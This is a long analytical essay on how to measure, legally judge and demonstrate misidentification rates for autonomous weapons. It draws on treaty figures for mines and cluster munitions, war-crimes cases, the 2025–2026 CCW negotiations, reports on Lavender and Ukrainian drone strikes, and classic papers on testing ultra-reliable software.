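Probabilities cause unease partly because a failure rate summarises many engagements, while a commander launches one munition over one place. Suppose a weapon is tested in ten districts, with equal numbers of engagements in each, and misidentifies its target in 1% of them overall. The rate could be 0.2% in nine districts and 8.2% in the tenth, a port full of cranes and container carriers. A commander who relied on the 1% figure over the port would underestimate the risk of misidentification by a factor of about eight.

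This is a good reason to measure the rate for ports, but it doesn't make rates useless. Testing ten districts separately takes ten times as many clean engagements as testing one, though, and the port may be different on a market day or after a bombardment. Eventually the commander runs out of relevant test data and has to judge whether today's conditions resemble those in the tests, which is the kind of assessment the ICRC has in mind.

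Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that gunners also know their weapons only through probability distributions. Wood points out that users cannot control long-range artillery, anti-tank mines or fire-and-forget missiles after release, yet few people consider these weapons inherently immoral.

The comparison with artillery holds only in part, because nearly all of a gun's shells land in an area much smaller than the one a munition may search. Suppose half of the shells land within 100 metres of the aimpoint, scattered in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. (Real shells usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it.) About 6% then land more than 200 metres away, and about 0.2% more than 300 metres away. The gunner can't say where the next shell will land but can find out who is within 300 metres, an area of about 0.28 square kilometres. If the munition searches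 a box ten kilometres square, a misidentified bus could be anywhere in 100 square kilometres. The commander would have to find out who is in an area about 350 times as large.

Even if the operator shrinks the box to 500 metres square, so that it covers less ground than the gunner's circle, the two attacks still differ in time. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, whereas the munition might circle for ten. In ten minutes a bus travelling at 20 metres per second covers 12 kilometres. A commander who sees an empty box at launch therefore has little idea what will be in it ten minutes later, unless troops have closed the roads.

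Gunners also understand why shells scatter, and they measure the wind and air temperature on the day and correct for them. Nobody has an equivalent correction for a classifier. The ICRC treats the gunner's choice of a specific target at a specific time and place as the main difference, so it can accept artillery without contradicting itself.

### What the user adds

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, answers the problem of averages by arguing that people should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a given user uses it, rather than rate the weapon itself. For example, a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice gets in a laboratory. Wood therefore recommends comparing soldiers who have autonomous weapons with soldiers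 who have conventional ones.

A munition's users can't fix its classifier, but they can choose where and when it flies. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that senses radar echoes, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may still be in the fields.

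Limits like these can make a general error rate informative about a particular attack. If a weapon mistakes 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles for a target and 1,000 are likely to pass, the chance of striking one is about 10%. A commander who picks a small box, a short time limit and an hour when only five are likely to pass cuts that chance to about 1 in 2,000. This estimate could be much too low if any of the five is an excavator, because the weapon may mistake excavators for targets more often than other vehicles. A commander would have to know about that weakness to avoid attacking where excavators might be.

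If reliability depends on both the weapon and its crew, test results from the maker's engineers are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform with tired conscripts who have had two days of training. Wood's view therefore supports testing with the troops who will use the weapon, and perhaps repeating the tests when crews change.

The ICRC can accept nearly all of Wood's limits, because it recommends very similar ones on area, duration, number of engagements and type of target. But it wants them in a treaty, and it wants autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians. In November 2026 states meeting in Geneva failed to agree a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) said it regretted.

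The ICRC wants binding rules partly because of the history of landmines. States restricted them in 1980, judged the restrictions insufficient, and added requirements such as fencing and monitoring in 1996. The next year, most states banned anti-personnel mines instead of restricting them. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and the history of mines suggests that restrictions may do too little even when states agree to them. However, the 1997 ban left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the munition is more like those.

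The clearest remaining disagreement is about attacks on people. Wood suggests that a fully autonomous system could clear an enemy trench if its users confined it to the trench and to a short period. Nobody expects gunners shelling a trench to make a new judgement for each shell, so Wood sees no need for one before each of the system's attacks. The ICRC would prohibit such a system, because a soldier in the trench may be wounded or trying to surrender. It could add that gunners aim at the trench, whereas the system picks out the wounded soldier as a target. That difference matters in law, which forbids making a wounded soldier the object of attack.

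### Errors that nobody can explain

A commander can learn from a failure rate how often a munition fails, but not why. Wood argues, however, in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that users need to predict a weapon's behaviour more than they need to explain it. Soldiers learn in training when a weapon works and when it doesn't, without becoming engineers. An explanation is no use during an unsupervised mission, because nobody is there to read it. A list made beforehand of every factor that might affect the weapon's behaviour would be unmanageably long or incomplete. Wood accepts that explanations help engineers train a system and find faults.

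Wood also separates predicting what a weapon will do from predicting what it will do in a given situation. No one can say in advance what a drone or a soldier will do in an unmapped tunnel, because no one knows what is in it. Combat dogs are opaque too, and handlers still rely on them.

Some weapons predictably do the wrong thing. Wood describes the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If a user fires it near a civilian transmitter and it hits that transmitter, the user is at fault.

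This example supports the ICRC's position as much as Wood's. Anyone can predict the missile's mistakes because its rule can be stated in a sentence. An explanation lets users work out what the weapon will do in cases that nobody has tested. Without such a rule, users learn the munition's weaknesses only from errors in tests. Suppose the classifier always misidentifies one type of crane lorry, which makes up one in 100,000 civilian vehicles. A test on 100,000 randomly chosen vehicles would have a 37% chance of including none of these lorries. An engineer who knew that the classifier relied on, say, a long barrel-like shape could have guessed the problem without any test.

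Wood is probably right that a commander doesn't need an explanation of each dive the munition makes, and the ICRC is right that somebody needs a working understanding of what triggers it. The weapon's reviewer could have that understanding and give commanders a list of places to avoid. Wood concedes that training can't cover every scenario and that learned systems will sometimes surprise their users. Wood's argument also excludes weapons that keep learning in use, for which even a good list could soon be out of date.

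### Responsibility for an unforeseeable error

Critics of autonomous weapons also argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an error that nobody could have foreseen. The ICRC says only that commanders remain accountable for judging an attack lawful, and leaves the wider problem of accountability out of its paper.

Wood replies that a person can control something without supervising it. He imagines a smart office thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. When a colleague with a medical condition visits, the thermostat lowers the temperature and the colleague suffers. The owner was in control but forgot about the colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but uses it with gross negligence. On this view, a commander who launches a munition without learning its weaknesses is responsible for what it hits. The ICRC also compares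 using a weapon nobody understands to blind firing, so the two sides agree about the careless commander.

They have more trouble with a careful commander. Suppose the commander read the test report, kept the munition away from road crews and checked the area, and the munition still struck a bus because of a weakness that no test had found. The commander was not negligent, and perhaps nobody was. The same can be true when a shell with a hidden defect falls short and kills civilians. But the munition's weakness exists in every copy, so it could cause the same accident many times before anyone notices the pattern. Once the first case is known, further such strikes are foreseeable, and whoever keeps using the munition is choosing to accept them. The first case becomes known only if somebody investigates the strikes and reports back.

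A measured failure rate makes it easier to hold people responsible. If a force launches 1,000 munitions and each has a one in 1,000 chance of striking a civilian vehicle, there is a 63% chance of at least one such strike. The commander cannot know which vehicle will be hit, but can hardly call the strike unforeseeable.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues from experience that a person should make the lethal decision. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's. Ramos thinks that software might have flagged the contradictions that day, and that autonomous weapons may work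 over open ocean or at high altitude. But Ramos would not let them make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend.

The case is weak evidence that human judgement prevents errors, since an experienced leader with nearly every advantage made the mistake. How often people err matters for setting the standard for a weapon. The case is better evidence about responsibility, because one person knew what the decision had been and answered for it at once. A commander who launches an autonomous munition could do the same, provided someone had explained beforehand what the munition tends to mistake for a tank.

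## What failure probability weapons law tolerates

A commander who knows how often the munition misidentifies targets still needs to know what rate the law accepts. Some weapons rules contain failure rates, but those rates all concern explosives that go off at the wrong time or not at all.

### Mines, cluster munitions, fuzes and warheads

The firmest treaty figures are in Amended Protocol II, which states adopted in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The figures apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, typically a battery that runs flat, and no more than 1 mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

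The two figures are consistent. If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct and the back-up fails on 1% of those, 1 in 1,000 mines stays dangerous. A maker who relies on that multiplication has to show that no single fault disables both mechanisms. The munition's three looks at one bus raised the same problem of failures with a shared cause.

The Protocol obliges states to design and build mines to these limits, but it does not specify a number of tests or a confidence level. At 95% confidence, 29 trials without a failure support the 10% limit, and 2,995 are needed to support the 1 in 1,000 limit. A state that had tested 100 mines without a failure could rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so its data would support the first limit but not the second.

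The Protocol sets no maximum failure probability for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which are closer to the invented munition. It requires them to have self-destruct or similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

The states that negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions based its exemption on design features instead of a failure rate. They banned weapons that scatter small bomblets, partly because bomblets had left far more duds in war than in tests. They exempted munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles with their own sensors, qualifies. The treaty therefore treats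 the ability to select a target as a safety feature, but sets no limit on how often a submunition may select the wrong vehicle.

The United States, which has not joined that convention, set a maximum dud rate instead. A 2008 Pentagon policy would have barred its forces, after 2018, from using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped that limit for existing stocks, which commanders may use until better munitions replace them.

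Engineers use much smaller numbers. The US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, allows at most a one in a million chance that a fuze arms or fires before its arming sequence begins. American nuclear safety criteria from 1968 allow a one in a billion chance of an accidental nuclear detonation over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash.

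| Rule | Failure that it limits | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | Scattered anti-personnel mine has not self-destructed after 30 days | 10% | Treaty law |
| Amended Protocol II | The mine still works after 120 days | 1 in 1,000 | Treaty law |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Submunition remains dangerous | None, but five required features | Treaty law |
| US cluster munitions policy, 2008 to 2017 | Submunition does not explode | 1% | National policy |
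| MIL-STD-1316 | Fuze arms or fires before arming begins | 1 in a million | Engineering standard |
| US nuclear safety criteria | Accidental nuclear detonation, normal conditions | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime | Engineering criterion |
| US nuclear safety criteria | Accidental nuclear detonation in an accident | 1 in a million per accident | Engineering criterion |

None of these figures concerns misidentification. A practical reason is that engineers can attribute a dud rate to the mine or the fuze more or less wherever it is used, whereas a misidentification rate depends heavily on what else is on the road.

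The fuze figure is a poor precedent for promising one misidentification per million engagements. It mainly protects the weapon's own crew. Engineers reach it by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent safety features, which respond to different physical events such as the shock of firing and the spin of the shell. The munition's classifier has no such independent features.

### Rockets on Zagreb and shells on Knin

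Judges have dealt with inaccurate weapons, but not with learned classifiers. In May 1995 Milan Martić, who led the Croatian Serbs' self-declared republic, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and injured more than 200. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2007. The rockets were unguided Orkans, fired from about their maximum range of 50 kilometres, where their error was about 1,000 metres in any direction. Each rocket spread its bomblets over about two hectares.

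The judges concluded that the Orkan was "incapable of hitting specific targets", given its characteristics and the range in that instance, and called it an indiscriminate weapon. They did not calculate a probability, but we can estimate a rough one by assuming that half of the rockets burst within 1,000 metres of the aimpoint, scattered in a bell curve. Each rocket's bomblets cover two hectares, a circle with a radius of about 80 metres, so fewer than 1 rocket in 200 would cover the aimpoint. A weapon that misses more than 99% of the time is easy to classify as indiscriminate, and the judgment gives little help with one that misses 10% of the time.

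In 2011 the same tribunal relied on a figure when it convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly over the shelling of Knin and three other towns in August 1995. The trial judges treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at that target, and took shells that landed farther away as evidence that the gunners had aimed at civilian areas. On appeal in 2012, all five judges agreed that the trial judges had not based the 200-metre limit on any evidence, and a majority of three acquitted Gotovina.

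The way shells scatter supports the appeal judges on this point, because no single distance can be right for both an accurate battery and a less accurate one. If half of a battery's shells land within 60 metres of the aimpoint, only about 1 in 2,200 lands more than 200 metres away, and a cluster of such shells would be suspicious. If half land within 150 metres, because the guns are older or farther away, about 29% land beyond 200 metres even when the gunners aim lawfully every time.

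Neither case set a tolerable failure rate. The tribunal used the weapon's scatter as evidence of what the accused had aimed at. Still, the Gotovina appeal suggests that judges given a misidentification figure would probably want to know whether it came from data on the classifier in question over the kind of terrain where it was used.

### How much doubt is too much

The general rules on attacks contain no figures either. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and it has a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. States disagree about how much doubt triggers these presumptions. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

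A reviewer might express doubt as the probability that a vehicle the munition is about to strike is civilian. That probability depends on the ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks, even when the picture and the score are identical. If the munition recognises every tank and mistakes 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, the probability is about 1% where there are 100 civilian vehicles for each tank and 50% where there are 10,000.

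A fixed threshold therefore applies a different standard of doubt in every area. Engineers could make the threshold depend on traffic, so that the munition needed a higher score to strike over a busy road. The operator would then have to estimate the traffic before launch, and too low an estimate would let the munition strike on too low a score.

An average error rate also doesn't show which strikes were most doubtful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 strikes hit civilian vehicles, and 8 of those 10 are among the 12 strikes whose scores only just passed the threshold. The average doubt is 1%, but each of those 12 vehicles was more likely to be civilian than not. The presumption applies to each person or object separately, so a reviewer should ask the maker for the error rate just above the threshold as well as the overall rate.

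The duty to take feasible precautions is also hard to turn into a number. Amended Protocol II defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC argues that what is feasible depends on what other weapons an army has, so a misidentification rate of 1% could be acceptable at first but become unacceptable once the army owns a munition with a rate of 0.1%.

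### Could a rate make a weapon indiscriminate by nature?

A failure probability could in principle be high enough to make a weapon unlawful. If a munition were as likely to dive at a civilian vehicle as at a tank, its classifier would be useless, and nobody could direct the munition at a military objective by choosing "armoured vehicle" on a screen. Such a weapon might still be lawful if users could confine it to an area that contained only targets, but then only the choice of area would direct it at military objectives.

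Above that floor it is hard to find a natural place for a limit, because the share of strikes that are wrong depends on the mix of vehicles present. Suppose a poor classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 and the munitions engage every tank. Half of all strikes would be wrong where there are 100 civilian vehicles for each tank, but only about 1 in 1,000 would be wrong over a desert front line with one civilian lorry for every ten tanks.

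So the share of wrong strikes depends on where a weapon is used, while the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature concerns the weapon itself. The weapon's normal or expected use links the two. If a maker sells a munition for use over towns, and at least half of its strikes there would hit civilian vehicles, a reviewer has a strong case for calling it indiscriminate by nature. That case mostly disappears if the maker sells the same munition only for use at sea or in empty desert. The Martić judges reasoned similarly, relying on the distance from which the rocket was fired as well as on the rocket itself.

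This leaves a loophole, because a maker can describe the expected use narrowly and sell the munition to an army that will use it anywhere. A reviewer could partly close the loophole by looking at where the buyer's forces are likely to fight.

### "Adequately predictable and reliable"

States have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW for over a decade. Since 2024 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has worked on a draft of possible rules. This draft was the text most likely to state a standard of reliability for these weapons.

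The December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, did not try to set a tolerable failure probability. It would have prohibited the use of such weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also called for testing, with realistic simulations, and for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. The July 2026 draft report added a requirement that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be "adequately predictable and reliable", according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged states to keep the requirement, which it thought essential to meaningful human control.

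Predictability and reliability are different properties. Wood's anti-radiation missile is predictable but unreliable near civilian transmitters. A munition that makes one random mistake per million engagements is very reliable, but nobody can predict which engagement will go wrong. A clause that requires both properties would need a separate standard for each.

When states discussed the clause in September, the chair's latest wording no longer included "adequately", and several governments wanted it back. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the discussion. Australia wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep their effects within the law. Singapore said the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required.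 It joined France and Australia in asking for "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain preferred "sufficiently" and said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine thought the clause was common sense.

Nobody in that exchange answered the Emirati question with a figure. Australia's explanation comes closest to an answer, but it refers back to the law of war, which has no figure either. The word "adequately" would have made clear that perfection was not necessary, but it would not have helped a reviewer choose between a bound of 1% and a bound of 0.1%.

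Delegations also disagreed about whether the law already requires predictability. A delegate from Utrecht University, who also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that it does so implicitly, because nobody can take precautions or weigh expected civilian harm without foreseeing the effects of an attack. The delegate proposed spreading the content of the disputed words across other paragraphs, so that it would remain if the clause were removed. One suggestion was that states keep operational logs, which would let investigators count misidentifications afterward. The delegate also objected to deleting the word "variable" before "environments" in the paragraph on testing, because the paragraph would then allow tests in a narrow range of conditions.

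The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh21 (한겨레21), in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported on the last days of the talks. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that it agreed absolute predictability was unattainable and was not asking for it, but that the weapons still had to be predictable. Israel opposed the separate ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate. It argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria was baffled, because the paragraph had been in the text for a long time and no delegation had objected to it.

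Israel is right that the law judges attackers on the information available to them. But that information includes the munition's test record, and if nobody has collected one, it is hard to see how an attacker could reasonably assess the munition.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Hankyoreh21 found that the words predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable had all been removed, along with the ban on unforeseeable effects and the limit on the number of engagements. The reliability clause was replaced by something much weaker. A week later, the chair said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A reviewer can meet that requirement by learning that the munition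 misidentifies 9% of its targets over a motorway, without limiting that failure rate.

Paragraph 25 of the adopted text defines the weapons it covers as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's formal session, the chair stated for the record that a system is covered if it chooses its own objects within a category of targets. The hypothetical munition, which searches for any "armoured vehicle", is therefore covered.

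In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out a difficulty with the phrase "operating together" in the same paragraph. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the part that finds a target and the part that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. This also makes failure rates harder to measure. Testers can measure the misidentification rate of a fixed munition, but such a network has a different rate for each combination, and testers may never have tried some of them.

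Türkiye stated for the record that it read the "must" clauses as restating existing duties, and the references to control and human judgement as setting no new legal standard. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states supported using the group's work this way, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the Review Conference in November decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status, after Russia refused the word "negotiate".

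### No worse than a person

The law sets no numerical limit, so people have proposed benchmarks from outside it. The most popular is that a weapon should misidentify targets no more often than human crews do, which is close to the standard Cummings proposed for certification. This seems fair, and the limit would tighten as crews improve.

Nobody has a good figure for how often human crews misidentify the targets they fire on. People often quote friendly-fire statistics, such as the 35 of 148 Americans killed in action in the 1991 Gulf War who died from their own side's fire. But that is a share of deaths, not of the times crews fired, and it was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans.

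The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came closer in a 2017 investigation for the New York Times Magazine. They visited the sites of about 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians. In about half of those cases they could find no Islamic State target nearby. That suggests that roughly 1 strike in 10 killed civilians at a place with no visible military target, whether because of mistaken or outdated intelligence or for another reason. The coalition's own figures implied that 1 strike in 157 had killed civilians.

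These numbers are uncertain. Twenty cases in 100 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 13% to 29%, and the sample came from a few districts. Most of the strikes probably hit buildings rather than vehicles. Khan's later work on Pentagon records found a similar gap. The military blamed misidentification in 4% of the cases where it accepted that it had killed civilians, but misidentification was a major factor at 17% of the sites that reporters visited.

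So a standard based on human performance could allow a misidentification rate of 10%, or well under 1%, depending on whose count is used. A manufacturer would prefer the investigators' higher figure, but it would be perverse if an army's worst record gave its machines the easiest test.

Using the average crew as the benchmark also raises a legal problem. The law requires a commander to do everything feasible, and the average crew may not have done so. Accepting a weapon that only matched the average would mean tolerating some unlawful carelessness as well as honest mistakes. It would be better to compare the weapon with a well-trained crew that has time to look at the same scenes. An army could run that comparison in an exercise, without reconstructing past wars.

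### A matrix with a very wide lowest band

Risk managers often use a table that combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt this idea to weapons in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Their illustrative matrix has five levels of severity, from minimal to major, and five bands of likelihood. They rate each cell negligible, low, high or extreme.

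The lowest band of likelihood runs from 0 to 0.20. A munition that misidentified 19% of its targets would share it with one that misidentified one in a million. If the harm were "serious", the second-highest level, the matrix would rate both as negligible. If it were "major", it would rate both as low. (The matrix also labels likelihood with a percentage sign, although its scale runs from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. Read as percentages, the lowest band would end at 0.2%, a hundred times lower.)

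Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix as a starting point and describe two refinements. A regulator can move a risk up a band if the evidence for its likelihood is weak, which is sensible for a munition that has had few tests. The regulator then weighs the risk against the community's willingness to accept it, using a formula that compares how badly a weapon interferes with a legal principle to how important the opposing military interest is. But Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on the principles, because there is no consensus on them and any choice could look arbitrary, so the formula can't yet give a limit.

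Probability bands with limits at powers of ten would suit weapons better, and engineers already use them. Under the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a mishap is "occasional" if its probability over an item's life is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, "remote" down to 1 in a million, and "improbable" below that. Any mishap that could kill someone is "catastrophic". An occasional catastrophic mishap is a high risk, a remote one is serious and an improbable one is medium.

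These ratings determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk, but none of them forbids the weapon. For the munition, whose working life is a single flight, a 1 in 500 chance of striking a bus would need a signature from near the top of the procurement system, and a 1 in 5,000 chance would need one from a level below. A legal review could use the same approach even without an agreed limit, because it makes a named person responsible for the figure.

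### Rate times scale, and Lavender

A failure rate also leaves out how often an army uses a weapon. If each munition passes 1,000 civilian vehicles and no tanks, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per vehicle produces about 95 wrong strikes in 1,000 flights. Cutting the rate to one in a million reduces that to about one. But if the better munition is also cheap and the army launches 100,000 of them, they produce about 100 wrong strikes, even though the false-alarm rate is 100 times lower.

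Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses and by the number of people hurt each time. The best-known illustration is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. The officers said the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it about 90% accurate. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

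People approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But if the report is right, it is a rare case of an army knowingly accepting an error rate for identifying human targets. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample was 300 names with 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly have been from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the wrongly marked people it attacked, and the civilians killed beside them would be additional.

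Lavender's error rate looks far lower when measured against Gaza's population of about 2.2 million. By that measure, 3,700 wrong names means the system wrongly marked about 0.17% of civilians, or 1 in 600. An official might find that rate tolerable but balk at hearing that one name in ten on the list was wrong.

Expected harm is probably the best of these measures for a government deciding whether to buy a weapon in large numbers, but it fits the law badly because attackers assess proportionality separately for each attack. A munition with a 1% chance of striking a bus with 20 people aboard has an expected toll of 0.2 lives, which many commanders would accept to destroy a tank. If they accepted it 1,000 times, the munitions would hit about ten buses. Lawyers also disagree about whether the chance of misidentification belongs in the proportionality calculation or only under the separate duty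 to verify the target.

A limit on the expected number of wrong strikes across a whole campaign would therefore need new law. The December 2025 draft included one element of such a limit, a cap on how many engagements a weapon may undertake by itself, but states dropped it in September.

### Who could set a figure

A technical annex to a treaty would settle the matter most clearly. States have already agreed on failure rates for mines under the CCW, and those rates supplement general prohibitions without replacing them. An annex for munitions like the invented one would need more than a percentage. It might require, for example, that no more than 1 engagement in 1,000 is a misidentification, at 95% confidence, in test scenes with at least as many civilian vehicles per target as the area of use. Such an annex is unlikely soon, because decisions in Geneva require consensus and states there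 have not agreed even to use the word "negotiate".

In the meantime, a state can act alone. Article 36 leaves the form of a legal review open, and Buchan notes that a standing committee, a lone official or even a battlefield commander could carry one out. It would be better if the tolerable failure rate did not depend on who did the review. Before testing starts, a defence ministry could set a rate for each type of weapon and place of use, and then publish it. Publishing the rate would reveal something about the weapon to an enemy, but much less than a list of the things it mistakes for tanks would.

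Courts might be the first to settle what failure rate the law tolerates. If an autonomous munition destroys a bus and prosecutors charge the commander, judges will have to decide whether launching it was reckless, given the failure rate in the test report. They would need that report, a record of the traffic that day, and a measured failure rate for human crews in similar conditions. Armies could start collecting data on human crews now.

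## Whether one misidentification per million engagements can be demonstrated

A limit on misidentification is only useful if somebody can check whether a weapon meets it. For one misidentification per million engagements, the clean-run rule requires 2,995,731 engagements without an error at 95% confidence, or 4,605,168 at 99%. One error during the test raises the 95% requirement to about 4.7 million engagements, and two raise it to about 6.3 million. A munition would need a true misidentification rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90% chance of passing the 95% test without an error.

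### How often armies fire weapons

There are far too few live firings to demonstrate a rate of one misidentification per million engagements. The maker of AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991, counts more than 4,000 test shots, a large number for a guided weapon. If none of 4,000 shots had attacked the wrong kind of target, the record would only rule out a misidentification rate above about 1 in 1,300.

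The war in Ukraine has produced far larger numbers. Russia launched more than 100,000 drones, 60,000 glide bombs and 2,400 missiles in 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counted 5,131 launches of Shahed-type drones, Russia's main long-range attack drone, in that month, but only 886 hits. At that rate, 3 million hits would take about 280 years.

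Ukraine has the largest record. It logged 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Army of drones bonus program delivers results*. The ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* reports over a million more for part of 2026. The total of more than 1.8 million is about 60% of what the 95% test requires. Human pilots chose most of the targets. Only 29,000 of the 2025 strikes hit heavy vehicles, the listed category closest to the invented munition's targets. If one model of autonomous munition had carried out all 29,000 without an error, the 95% upper bound on its misidentification rate would be about 1 in 10,000.

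The record also provides little evidence about errors, because it counts confirmed hits on enemy targets. Ukrainian units earn points for each verified strike and exchange these points for drones and other equipment. A crew that hits a civilian bus gains nothing by submitting the video, so the record would contain few misidentifications whatever the true rate was.

### The 1993 arguments

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why testing cannot show that software fails extremely rarely. It considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, engineers testing one copy would expect to wait about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait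 114 years for the first failure.

Repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement may still leave testing impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the goal, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

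Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives an input and that engineers can test much faster than it runs in service. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They add that somebody must still judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

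The munition's classifier is fairly close to this exception. It can label a stored picture in a fraction of a second, so a computer could get through 3 million pictures in a few days. If there are 1,000 civilian vehicles for each tank, the test needs 3 billion pictures, which would take 1,000 computers the same few days. The obstacle is getting 3 billion pictures, about twice the number of motor vehicles in the world, and finding out what was really in each one.

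Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a reviewer should believe after a run without failures. If the reviewer starts with no opinion about the software, and it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Software that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. If a munition had made 3 million engagements without an error, the chance that it would complete another million without one would be 75%. A reviewer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to see a billion failure-free hours first, or start out almost convinced that the software is that reliable.

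Littlewood and Strigini then examine what else could justify such a strong starting belief, and find each source weak. A developer may have a good record with similar products, but after ten successes out of ten the probability that the next product succeeds is only 11/12, or about 92%. Repairs bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining several kinds of evidence, such as a test record and reviewers' belief in a proof, would raise the provable level only slightly.

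Neither paper denies that very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year, until a large outage in January 1990. They note that engineers knew this only from long use. They recommend arranging the surroundings so that the software need not be so reliable. At the time, under British nuclear industry guidance, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

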